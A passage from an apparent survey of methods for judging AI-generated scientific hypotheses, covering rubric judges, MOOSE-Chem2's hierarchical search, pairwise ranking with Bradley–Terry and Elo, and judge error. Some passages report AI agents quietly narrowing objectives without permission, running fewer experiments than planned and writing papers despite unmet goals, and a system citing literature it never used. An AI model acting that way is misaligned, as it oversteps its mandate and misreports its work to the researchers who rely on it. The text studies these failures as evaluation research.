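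Making a rubric clearer does not necessarily bring a judge closer to human opinion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without using human ratings and found that model judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, an expert complained that a model-written paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the paper's own method. The judge confidently gave credit for both rubric items on this subject because the paper discussed many earlier methods.

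Rubric marks can also be compared with results that a computer can check, as *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) did for agents analysing biological data. Only 5.9% of attempts reached the correct final result, but 94.2% earned some marks from the rubric. The correlation between the average rubric mark and the rate of correct results was 0.361. An agent could thus earn many marks for sensible-looking work and still get the wrong answer. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) therefore uses a program to check results against reference values and a model to mark the rest of the research.

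## Why the hypotheses are coarse and how detail is added

A hypothesis can get a full Matched Score by covering a paper's main ideas, even if no chemist could test it as written. *MOOSE-Chem2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "synthesize hierarchical 3D copper", meaning copper with fine structures built on larger ones. A *coarse-grained hypothesis* like this names a direction or the main components but not the method and conditions needed to test it. The paper's *fine-grained* version includes these details: soaking copper foil for 15 minutes at room temperature in a solution of ammonium persulfate (0.5 moles per litre) and sodium hydroxide (2 moles per litre) to form a layered copper oxide structure.

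Even this recipe stops at copper oxide, so a chemist who wants copper metal needs a further step, and it doesn't say what to measure afterwards. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) scores specificity separately for problem, method, scope and testability, each from 0 to 3. The copper recipe would score well on method and badly on testability.

An experiment can be worthless if its hypothesis has too little detail. In one of the four attempts at automated research in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), the model's hypothesis was too simple to support any conclusion, and the models did not detect this even when they reviewed the work.

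### Possible causes

The hypotheses may be coarse because MOOSE-Chem and ResearchBench represent each inspiration by a paper's title and abstract, and abstracts seldom give concentrations or reaction times. This is a conjecture, since neither study compared abstracts with full papers. It can't be the whole explanation, because MOOSE-Chem2 adds pages of temperatures and concentrations without looking up any papers, though these details may be wrong.

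Training may be another cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewarding likely text discourages new combinations of ideas. If so, it might also discourage detail, because "a strong acid" fits far more sentences than a particular acid at a particular concentration and is therefore a safer prediction. This too is a conjecture, and a preference for familiar text could just as well produce familiar details as no details.

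The scoring gives developers little reason to add detail. The Matched Score usually counts three key points at most, so a correct detail such as a temperature adds nothing to the score. ResearchBench's reference answers are also coarse. The answer for the quasicrystal absorber, for example, gives no dimensions for the grating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the benchmark for fine-grained hypotheses.

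In ResearchBench, a model chooses the better of two hypotheses using a prompt that describes additional detail as "neither an advantage nor a disadvantage". This is a sensible precaution against bias toward longer answers. The instruction can't have made the hypotheses vague, because another model writes them before the comparison. Scoring that ignores detail could make hypotheses vaguer if developers tuned their systems to it, or if a system used such scores to decide which drafts to keep. MOOSE-Chem does use scores to select drafts, and detail is not among its criteria, but nobody has measured how much this affects its hypotheses.

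Some prompts limit detail directly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) instructs models to return the hypothesis as a single declarative sentence, which leaves no room for a detailed procedure. *Before the Action* instead instructs them to name concrete entities, processes or relationships and to add a numbered plan for validating the hypothesis. But a general request for detail may not be enough. ResearchBench already instructs the model to propose a hypothesis with a specific methodology and to improve its drafts by adding or changing details.

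The explanation behind MOOSE-Chem2 is that the right details are hard to find. If a direction is new, no database lists the best reagent or temperature for it, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Yang and colleagues write a fine-grained hypothesis as

h_f = {h_c, d₁, …, d_m}

where h_c is the coarse hypothesis and each d is an edit that either adds a detail or deletes an unnecessary concept. Choosing m edits from n candidates gives n! / (m!(n − m)!) combinations. With 100 candidates and ten correct edits, that is about 17 trillion. In practice nobody knows n or m, and the choices depend on one another, since a good temperature for one solvent may boil another. This explanation has the most evidence behind it, because Yang and colleagues built a search around it and compared the results with simpler searches. The evidence is still indirect, since a better search could help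 for other reasons.

### The search, step by step

MOOSE-Chem2 starts from a research question, a survey of existing methods and a coarse hypothesis. It adds detail to the hypothesis in five levels, which Yang and colleagues worked out with chemists. The table applies these levels to an invented example, a sponge that removes lead from water.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
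| 1. Mechanism | Why the process should work | Lead binds to the surface of a metal oxide, and acid releases it |
| 2. General components | The types of material needed | A metal oxide, a porous support and a weak acid |
| 3. Specific components | Which substances to use | Iron oxide, a cellulose sponge and vinegar |
| 4. Full details | Exact identity, structure and purity | Magnetite (one form of iron oxide), 99% pure |
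| 5. Conditions | How to carry out the experiment | Soak for 30 minutes at room temperature, then rinse for ten |

At each level, the program goes through the same steps:

1. **Edit.** The model adds, changes or deletes one thing in the current hypothesis, then refines the result once for validity, novelty and specificity.
2. **Compare.** Three copies of the model each judge whether the new version is better than the old one and give reasons. A fourth copy decides which reasons are strongest. The program keeps the new version only if it wins.
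3. **Stop.** After three edits in a row bring no improvement, the program treats the current version as a *local optimum*, meaning that it has found no single edit that makes it better.
4. **Recombine.** The program runs this search three times from the same starting point, and the model merges the best features of the three results.

The merged hypothesis becomes the starting point for the next level. A complete run usually takes several hundred steps and sometimes about a thousand.

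### The smoothing argument

Yang and colleagues compare the search to climbing in a landscape where each point is a possible hypothesis and its height is the model's rating of it. A *greedy search* takes any upward step it finds and stops when there are none. If the landscape is rugged, the search may stop on a small hill far from the highest peak. For example, a search that fixes the temperature at 80 °C too early may reject a better solvent because it boils at 60 °C.

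Searching the levels in order is supposed to make the landscape smoother. When the model evaluates "a metal oxide", its assessment should reflect all the specific oxides and conditions the hypothesis might use, good and bad. Averaging over them evens out the small hills, so the search is less likely to get stuck. Yang and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal and keeps the slow trend.

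This depends on an assumption, which Yang and colleagues "hypothesize" is true, that the model's rating of a general idea combines the prospects of its specific versions. Their drawings of the smoother landscape are schematic. They could test the assumption by having the model rate a general idea and then a sample of its specific versions, and checking whether the first rating tracks the average of the others.

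Smoothing can also lead the search away from the best answer. Suppose three recipes based on one material each deserve 6 out of 10, while three based on another deserve 2, 3 and 9. The averages are 6 and 4.7, so a search guided by averages would choose the first material and miss the recipe that deserves a 9. Yang and colleagues say the model may weight promising versions more heavily, which would help. The example also shows that the best choices at the higher levels don't always lead to the best complete hypothesis, although Yang and colleagues call it "obvious" that the best hypothesis can be built from them.

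### Results on 51 papers

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the 51 chemistry papers from MOOSE-Chem. Two chemists wrote a fine-grained version of each published hypothesis, and GPT-4o-mini ran the search. A language model then divided each published hypothesis into components and scored how well the generated hypothesis recovered each one, from 0 (absent) to 3 (an exact match). *Soft recall* is the share of components that scored above 0. *Hard recall* is the total score divided by the maximum possible score. If four components score 3, 1, 0 and 0, soft recall is 50% and hard recall is 4/12, or 33%.

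| Method | Soft recall | Hard recall |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, without levels | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| Greedy search with self-consistency (three searches merged, without levels) | 31.5% | 17.7% |
| Hierarchical search | 40.4% | 23.0% |

The hierarchical search did best but still missed about 60% of the published components entirely. Dividing hard recall by soft recall shows that components scoring above 0 averaged about 1.7 out of 3 with the hierarchical search and about 1.8 with plain greedy search, so the hierarchical search improved on greedy search by touching on more components, not by describing them more accurately. Recall doesn't penalize wrong details, which gives long answers with many guesses an advantage.

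The hierarchy may not be the only reason the hierarchical search did better. Its prompt lists the five levels and mentions solvents, pressure, reaction time and purity, while the prompt for the simpler searches omits this list. A flat search with the same checklist might recover some of the same components. The hierarchical search also continues until it finds no more improvements at each of five levels, instead of at just one, so it has more chances to add detail. Using several judges also helped. With only one judge for each comparison, the hierarchical search's soft recall fell to 32.4%, about the same as that of the flat search with three merged runs.

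For each paper, two chemistry doctoral students ranked one hypothesis from each method. They preferred the hierarchical search to greedy search in 76.5% of cases (39 of 51) and to greedy search with self-consistency in 74.5%. They could see the published hypothesis, so their rankings partly reflect how closely each hypothesis resembled it.

GPT-4o-mini also compared the results, judging each pair six times with the order switched halfway to offset position bias. It rated the hierarchical search better overall than greedy search in 73.5% of cases, but the same model had guided the search, so this mostly shows that the search found hypotheses the model rates highly. Novelty did not improve. The hierarchical search won on novelty in 41.2% of comparisons with greedy search and lost in 40.2%. Against the version with self-consistency, it won in 42.2% and lost in 49.5%.

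### Precise but wrong

The copper recipe appears to come from a paper on thermocells, which turn low-grade heat into electricity. MOOSE-Chem2's detailed hypothesis for that question specifies an alloy of 70% copper and 30% nickel with a titanium dioxide coating 100 nanometres thick, deposited in a potassium sulfate solution at 25 °C. The published method instead oxidises copper foil by soaking it. The generated recipe also omits the source of the metal, since a potassium sulfate solution contains no copper or nickel to deposit. In the notes, the expert nevertheless praises the match with the published copper electrodes.

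Another of the printed hypotheses was unsafe. The question concerned diazo transfer, a reaction that uses azides, and MOOSE-Chem2 proposed running it at 95–105 °C. The expert noted that azide reagents can explode at high temperatures, but called the temperature "a minor point" and still preferred this hypothesis to the two from the simpler searches. That may be a fair way to compare research ideas, but not to judge whether a chemist could follow the instructions, because the temperature is the kind of detail the system is meant to supply.

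A chemist working from a coarse hypothesis would make such choices and would probably choose a safer temperature. Fine-grained hypotheses include these choices, often with a reason. The reason given for the temperature in the hypothesis for the azide reaction is that it is "based on literature findings", although the search does not use any literature.

Yang and colleagues also started each search from the real paper's coarse hypothesis. This gave the program an important advantage, because a scientist with an open question would have to find that direction first. In An and Yang's combined system, which uses MOOSE-Chem2 as its second program, MOOSE-Chem with an initial hint recovered 15.4% of the published elements. When the system added detail to a hypothesis it had chosen itself, it recovered only 12.7%, so the extra detail did not make up for a poor choice of direction.

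An and Yang also had a model that knew the published answer criticise the results without revealing that answer. Recall reached 27.0% with four rounds of this strong feedback, but stayed near 22% with ordinary feedback however many rounds they ran. More searching evidently helps less than better information about which details are wrong. The figures are also low partly because they used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024. A current model would probably supply more correct details.

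### Fluent answers without a mechanism

*Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested a related weakness. Its benchmark contains 2,645 problems from papers on materials, mostly battery materials. Each problem describes a material and what is going wrong with it, and the system has to propose a change and explain why it would help. The scores don't depend on matching the published answer.

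One example is a battery cathode in which lithium moves slowly and capacity fades. A vague answer is that "optimizing composition and microstructure" can improve transport and conductivity. A specific answer is to replace some of the metal with molybdenum and niobium, which would keep open the channels that lithium moves through. The two scored similarly for coherent reasoning (0.74 for the vague answer and 0.69 for the specific one, out of 1), but the vague answer scored 0.03 for mechanistic specificity, compared with 0.51 for the specific one. The specific answer also scored slightly higher overall than the published hypothesis, although its solution was different.

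Most systems' answers resembled the vague one. In the table, ChemDFM-8B is a small model trained for chemistry, AI-Researcher is a general research agent, and Open Co-Scientist is an open-source program modelled on Google's Co-Scientist.

| Source of the hypotheses | Coherent reasoning | Mechanistic specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 0.763 | 0.207 | 0.467 |
| ChemDFM-8B | 0.554 | 0.171 | 0.427 |
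| Gemini, prompted directly | 0.746 | 0.038 | 0.388 |
| Gemini with retrieval | 0.745 | 0.040 | 0.388 |
| AI-Researcher | 0.740 | 0.039 | 0.386 |
| Open Co-Scientist | 0.739 | 0.042 | 0.379 |

Retrieval barely changed Gemini's specificity, which suggests that giving a model more text does not by itself make its answers more specific. ChemDFM-8B's answers were much more specific, so training on chemistry may help. But it also had the lowest plausibility score, 0.385 compared with about 0.50 for the others, and 27% of its answers were in the category "novel but implausible". As with MOOSE-Chem2, adding detail created more opportunities for error.

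The scores are crude. A program calculates specificity by looking for 80 listed terms, quantities with units and the names of laboratory techniques, and by comparing the length of the mechanism with that of the hypothesis. Even filler words such as "novel" and "promising" raise the score slightly. The coherence score depends largely on how many words neighbouring steps share and how long the steps are, so a well-written but false argument could score well. On a third measure, whether a hypothesis addresses the problem, the published hypotheses scored lower than those of every system in the table.

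Sourav and colleagues chose formulas because they always give the same result and cost little to run. They found that padding answers with jargon lowered the specificity score, but an answer that used the listed terms, units and techniques without showing any understanding of them should still score well. Their overall scores had 40% agreement with the preferences of one Gemini judge and 60% with those of another. The large gap between the general systems and the published papers is probably real, but the exact numbers mean little.

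### Do models learn from the results?

Wrong details would matter less if a model could run an experiment, notice that its hypothesis had failed and revise it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) studied this ability in more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, testing flames and watching for colour changes. Each test used up some of a limited sample, so a good chemist would choose tests that ruled out several possibilities at once.

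The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the agents' written records as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. Claude also marked which steps depended on which. The table shows how often certain patterns appeared.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
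| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. Untested hypotheses were more common (63%) in the tasks that most depended on forming and testing hypotheses. Human annotators agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time, but they checked only 25 records. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and an agent may have considered a result without mentioning it. Chemists' notebooks leave out steps too, so comparing the agents with human chemists would make these percentages easier to interpret.

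Ríos-García and colleagues also measured what predicted success. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained. The *scaffold*, the software that prompts a model and connects it to its tools, accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds won't fix the problem and that developers should train models to reason scientifically. But they compared only two fairly similar scaffolds, neither of which made the agent track its hypotheses.

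*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a scaffold that changed how an agent recorded its reasoning. With planning alone, the agent moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never stated a belief and updated it. When a protocol required it to record how strongly it believed each hypothesis, it also updated those beliefs and linked every change to a piece of evidence. However, a clearer record doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches better conclusions.

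Newer models still have trouble acting on evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave data-analysis tasks to agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, then removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer. The agents often noticed that evidence was missing but gave the original answer anyway. With the evidence removed, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit, though this test had only 22 tasks. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most agents that kept their answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

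Agents can also make a detailed plan coarser as they carry it out. *Into the Unknown* gave nine agents detailed specifications for open research problems and found all 105 submissions incomplete or below the standard the scientists had set. In a sample of 64, the researchers found agents running fewer experiments than the plan required, substituting an easier comparison or narrowing the objective without permission. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met the scientific objectives but wrote the paper anyway.

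## Ranking candidates by comparing them in pairs

A language model can write a hundred hypotheses in an afternoon, but a laboratory can usually test only a few. When Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists received its 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five for laboratory testing. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system that chooses hypotheses automatically. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs, and the system tests only the four highest-rated ones against patient data. With either system, a good hypothesis that ranks too low is never tested.

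Many systems compare hypotheses in pairs because model judges give nearly every hypothesis a high score when they rate them one at a time. In the scientific subjects covered by *Before the Action*, 95% to 98% of a judge's ratings were 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, a judge can still choose between two hypotheses that it would have given the same score.

### ResearchBench's ranking test

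For each paper, Liu and colleagues compare the published hypothesis with 15 generated ones. Ten are generated from the research question and some of the true inspirations, so they may contain part of the published idea. The other five are generated from the question and highly ranked distractors. The judge receives the question and two hypotheses and predicts which would work better in a real experiment. The judge is told that language models proposed both, which is untrue of the published hypothesis.

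Each pair appears twice, in opposite orders. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that favour the published hypothesis. The next three columns come from a separate analysis of how often each judge was right in both orders, in only one, or in neither. As a check, the last column gives the accuracy implied by those three figures, counting a pair judged correctly in only one order as half.

| Judge | Reported accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Implied accuracy |
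|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.06% | 8.17% | 39.17% | 52.67% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 40.13% | 1.33% | 64.83% | 33.83% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.11% | 12.83% | 51.67% | 35.50% | 38.7% |
| Qwen Turbo | 45.48% | 15.00% | 45.67% | 39.33% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 45.49% | 13.83% | 49.67% | 36.50% | 38.7% |
| Qwen Plus | 45.56% | 5.67% | 69.33% | 25.00% | 40.3% |
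| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.86% | 13.67% | 58.17% | 28.17% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.65% | 5.83% | 91.67% | 2.50% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.60% | 27.00% | 61.50% | 11.50% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.99% | 76.44% | 21.83% | 1.74% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.59% | 77.67% | 19.17% | 3.17% | 87.3% |

The reported accuracy is higher than the implied accuracy for nine models, by more than ten points for Llama-3.1-70B, and lower for the best two. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is the small sample mentioned earlier, since the order analysis probably covered only about 40 papers. If those papers were unusual, both sets of figures could be correct. The repeat test on newer papers gives this explanation some support, because the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders changed in the direction that would narrow the gap for nine of the 11 models.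 The same seven models fall below 50% on either calculation, but the exact accuracies are not very reliable.

### Position bias

A judge that always chose the hypothesis it read first would score 50%, because it would be right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this, choosing a different hypothesis in each order for 91.67% of pairs, so its accuracy of 55.65%, the fourth highest in the table, reflects very little judgement.

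This result also complicates Liu and colleagues' conclusion that ranking improves with more parameters and better training. Llama-3.1-70B is the larger model and gave contradictory answers much less often, but it came last because its consistent answers were mostly wrong.

Liu and colleagues attribute position bias to the way language models predict each piece of text from what came before. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 work the same way and gave contradictory verdicts on only about a fifth of pairs. Liu and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 wrong verdicts and attributed 83 to the order of the hypotheses and 11 to pairs in which both were reasonable. Order can't explain that large a share of every judge's errors, because about 73% of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong verdicts came from pairs that it got wrong in both orders.

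Newer judges are much more consistent. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models 500 pairs of computer science proposals, each pair in both orders. GPT-4o kept its verdict on overall quality when the order was swapped in only 45.0% of pairs, while the ten others kept theirs in 70.6% to 92.5%. Qwen3-Max was the most consistent, but it agreed with human experts only about four percentage points more often than GPT-4o did.

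Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts stops position from favouring either hypothesis. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is in effect a tie, so the comparison still doesn't show which hypothesis is better.

### Why some judges score below 50%

Judges that scored well below 50% must have favoured the generated hypotheses, because position bias only pulls accuracy towards 50%. GPT-4o Mini chose the same hypothesis in both orders for about 35% of pairs, and in 96% of those it chose the generated one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for about 81% of pairs, and in 96% of those it chose the published one. Both models could evidently tell the two kinds of hypothesis apart, although they favoured opposite kinds.

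One of the printed examples suggests that detail may attract a judge to the generated text. For the earlier astronomy question about how giant black holes and their galaxies grow, the published hypothesis is simply that some galaxies grew faster than their black holes. The generated one includes companion galaxies, inflows of cold gas and a plan to measure them with a particular telescope. GPT-4o chose the generated one. The instructions tell judges to give no credit for detail or complexity, but a judge may not follow them.

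Some of the generated hypotheses may also be better ideas than the published ones. Nobody has tested them, and a journal accepting one idea doesn't mean that every alternative is worse. But this seems unlikely to explain nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's consistent choices.

### Could a judge win on style?

A high score can also be misleading, because a judge might recognise the published hypothesis from its wording. In the astronomy example, the published hypothesis cites as evidence a black hole that astronomers had already detected, while the generated one describes what "we will quantify". A judge that knows nothing about galaxies could choose correctly by picking the text that reads like a finding. The 15 generated hypotheses also come from similar procedures, so one stylistic cue might distinguish the published hypothesis from all of them.

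Language models worded both hypotheses, but the published one was extracted from a paper and summarises finished work, while the generated one proposes work that nobody has done.

Two fairly easy tests could check for this. In the first, a model would rewrite all 16 hypotheses in the same form and at the same length, with any results removed, before the judge compares them. In the second, the judge would compare the pairs without seeing the research question. If it still chose the published hypothesis about as often, its choices would depend little on which hypothesis answers the question better. Liu and colleagues report neither test, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.59% could reflect scientific judgement, sensitivity to style or both.

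### From verdicts to a ranking

ResearchBench only measures whether the published hypothesis beats each of the others. A scientist with 150 candidates needs them ranked, and comparing every pair would take 11,175 comparisons, or twice that if each pair is presented in both orders. The usual solution is to compare only some of the pairs and estimate a strength for each candidate from the results.

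The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each candidate i a strength sᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, which means maximising

Σ [y · ln P(i beats j) + (1 − y) · ln P(j beats i)]

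over all comparisons, where y is 1 if i won, 0 if j won and ½ for a tie.

Suppose a judge compares hypotheses A, B and C, with 15 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. The model's predictions depend only on differences in strength, so C's strength can be set to 0. The best fit is 0.69 for B and 1.39 for A. These strengths predict that A beats B in 67% of comparisons, B beats C in 67% and A beats C in 80%, exactly as observed. If A and C had never been compared, the model would still have predicted 80% from their results against B. It can therefore rank many candidates without every pair being compared.

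The prediction depends on the assumption that one number can describe each candidate. A judge might prefer A to B because it is more novel, B to C because it is easier to test, and C to A because it matters more. If each preference were equally strong, the model would give all three the same strength, and the ranking would not show the judge's reasons.

### The Co-Scientist tournament

Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. They use essentially the same formula on a different scale, and change after every match. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated Q has an expected score of

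E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

and the new rating is R + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. In Co-Scientist every hypothesis starts at 1200. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, the winner of a match between two newcomers would rise to 1216 and the loser would fall to 1184. A newcomer that beat a hypothesis rated 1400 would gain about 24 points, because the result was less expected.

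The Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate about each pair before choosing a winner. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate prompt improved the rankings and reduced position bias. They also divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups, from the earliest tenth of each run to the latest. Both the best rating and the average rating of the top ten rose over time.

They caution that the ratings are not based on any independent ground truth. The ratings would rise if the hypotheses were improving, but also if the system were learning to match its own judge's biases. The second explanation is plausible because the Evolution agent refines the winning hypotheses and the Meta-review agent passes on patterns from the debates to the other agents. If the judge favored elaborate mechanisms, for example, that bias could spread through a whole run.

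Elo ratings also depend on the other candidates in the tournament. A hypothesis rated 1500 in one tournament may be worse than one rated 1300 in another, and the best of 100 bad hypotheses will still have a high rating. A laboratory can therefore use a ranking to decide what to test first, but not to decide whether any of the candidates are worth testing.

### HypoArena

HypoArena, the benchmark in *Before the Action* (July 2026), ranks models instead of individual hypotheses. It has 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation. Each case gives the facts from a finished document with its conclusions removed. Fifteen models propose hypotheses, with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them, and a judge compares their answers in pairs. The hypotheses extracted from the original document compete anonymously as a sixteenth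 entrant, so a model's answer doesn't have to resemble them to win.

The judge sees each pair of candidates in both orders and chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one candidate to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that treats ties as a separate outcome converts the verdicts into ratings.

The researchers ran the whole competition with two judges, Seed-2.0-pro and MiMo-v2-pro. Both produced the same top three in the same order (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4), and changing the judge moved an entrant by only 1.17 places on average. But the judges agreed on only 66.3% of single comparisons. The rankings are more stable than the individual judgments because each entrant takes part in thousands of comparisons, and many of the errors cancel out.

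A scientist choosing among hypotheses for one project can't count on the same effect. Each hypothesis may take part in only a handful of comparisons, and asking the same judge about the same pair again will often produce the same mistake. A judge that ranks models reliably may therefore still be poor at choosing which hypothesis to test.

The judges' rankings differed most for the hypotheses from the original documents. These won 57.8% of their matches and came fourth with Seed-2.0-pro as judge, but won 39.3% and came seventh with MiMo-v2-pro. As in ResearchBench, whether the published ideas looked better than the generated ones depended on the judge.

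*Before the Action* also argues that comparisons separate models better than individual ratings do. The comparison ratings span more than 360 points, while the average scores on a 1-to-5 scale all fall within one point of each other. The paper calculates that individual scoring compresses the differences by a factor of 430 to 725. But the two scales use different units, so multiplying the comparison ratings by ten would make this factor ten times larger. The gaps between models need to be large relative to the errors and in the right order. The ranking from experts' comparisons is better evidence on this, and it was close to the judge's ranking overall, though much less so in biomedicine.

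### Scoring hypotheses by their probability

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, from August 2026, tries to rank hypotheses without asking a model for a verdict. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore show it a background, a question and a hypothesis, and measure how predictable it finds the hypothesis. For a hypothesis with n tokens x₁ to xₙ, background b and question q, the score is

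S(h) = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | b, q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A lower score means the text was more predictable to the model. Dividing by n keeps hypotheses from scoring badly just because they are long. The model reads one hypothesis at a time, so position bias can't arise.

The researchers also tried a "raw" score. A model assigns each possible token a number called a logit, then rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The raw score uses the logit of the token that actually appears, without rescaling.

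They tested seven small and medium-sized models on 1,323 ResearchBench papers, each with 16 hypotheses. The table gives the share of papers for which the published hypothesis ranked first and the share of pairwise comparisons it won.

| Method | Published hypothesis ranked first | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.3% | 50% |
| Probability score, seven models | 27.8% to 36.8% | 68.8% to 74.3% |
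| Raw score, Gemma 2 2B (worst) | 13.5% | 45.8% |
| Raw score, Llama 3.2 1B (best) | 53.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, asked to list its top five | 16.6% | 37.4% |

GPT-5's 37.4% looks worse than random because of how the researchers counted. GPT-5 named only its top five, and the published hypothesis was missing from 58.3% of its lists. The researchers counted each missing hypothesis as losing to all 15 others, including the ten that GPT-5 had also left out. Counting those ten comparisons as ties raises GPT-5's figure to about 57%. That is still below the probability scores, but GPT-5 had to consider 16 hypotheses at once, while the judges in ResearchBench saw two at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, chose the published hypothesis in 81.59% of verdicts on such pairs, about the same as the best raw score. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that probabilities work better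 than prompted verdicts in general.

The best result is the highest of 14 combinations of model and score, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. It came from the smallest model tested, which has one billion parameters. Such a model knows relatively little science, so it is more likely that the score reflects something about the wording. The researchers acknowledge that the published hypotheses may simply be more fluent.

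Hints in the background, such as the two absorption mechanisms in the quasicrystal survey, could have the same effect, because a model predicts terms more easily when they are already in its input. Scoring each hypothesis again without its background would show how much of the advantage comes from this. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the training data for the two Llama models end in December 2023, before the papers appeared.

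A more basic objection is that a laboratory that always tested the most predictable hypothesis would tend to choose the most conventional one, if Liu and colleagues are right that models assign low probability to new combinations of ideas.

### How judge errors hide a real difference

Suppose a developer wants to know whether system A writes better hypotheses than system B. If A's hypothesis is truly better in 60% of pairs, a perfect judge would give A 60% of the wins. Now suppose that the judge is right only 70% of the time. That is realistic, since the judges that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with experts on 59.5% to 72.6% of comparisons. A wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

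0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

A ten-point lead over an even split has shrunk to four points, and smaller leads take many more comparisons to detect. With n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 0.98/√n. Reducing that margin to the size of the lead takes about 96 pairs for a ten-point lead and about 600 for a four-point lead.

| Judge's accuracy | A's share of wins | Pairs needed |
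|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 96 |
| 90% | 58% | 150 |
| 80% | 56% | 267 |
| 70% | 54% | 600 |
| 60% | 52% | 2,401 |

These numbers are minimums. A test of this size would miss the difference about half the time, because chance often makes the observed lead smaller than the true one. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many pairs. The pairs must also be independent, and pairs about the same paper are not independent, so 600 pairs from 40 papers may carry much less information than 600 pairs from 600 papers.

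The calculation also assumes that errors are symmetric, meaning that the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever system is better. Suppose instead that it likes B's style. It is right 85% of the time when B's hypothesis is better, but only 60% of the time when A's is. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.70. But A's share of the wins is now

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42

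The better system, A, loses, and collecting more pairs only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Errors that favour A would exaggerate its lead instead. Switching the order of the hypotheses doesn't help, because B's style is the same in either position.

Length is one possible source of such errors. When Chen and colleagues compared proposals from systems of similar strength, model judges rated the longer proposal better overall in 58.9% of their decisive verdicts. Human experts preferred the longer one in 55.8% of comparisons, so part of the preference may be justified. But a system could still win some comparisons by writing more.

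A developer can correct for asymmetric errors by having experts judge a sample of the same pairs. If the judge is right with probability a when A is better and with probability c when B is better, and A's observed share of wins is w, then A's true share is

(w + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

In the example this gives (0.42 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60, the correct answer. The sample must be large enough to estimate both error rates well, and it must come from the two systems in question, because a judge's bias may differ for another pair. The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as the truth.

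## Judging novelty automatically

Experts' verdicts can correct a biased judge only if the experts and the judge assess the same thing. With novelty they often don't, because a hypothesis can be new in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of novelty

The invented water filter can show the differences. Suppose someone has already published the idea of iron oxide in a cellulose sponge that people rinse with vinegar and reuse.

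| Meaning of "novel" | A proposal that qualifies | How a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Ferric oxide in a plant-fibre foam, regenerated with dilute acetic acid" | Look for the same strings of words in existing texts |
| Far from known papers | Playing music to the water until the lead settles | Turn texts into lists of numbers and measure their similarity |
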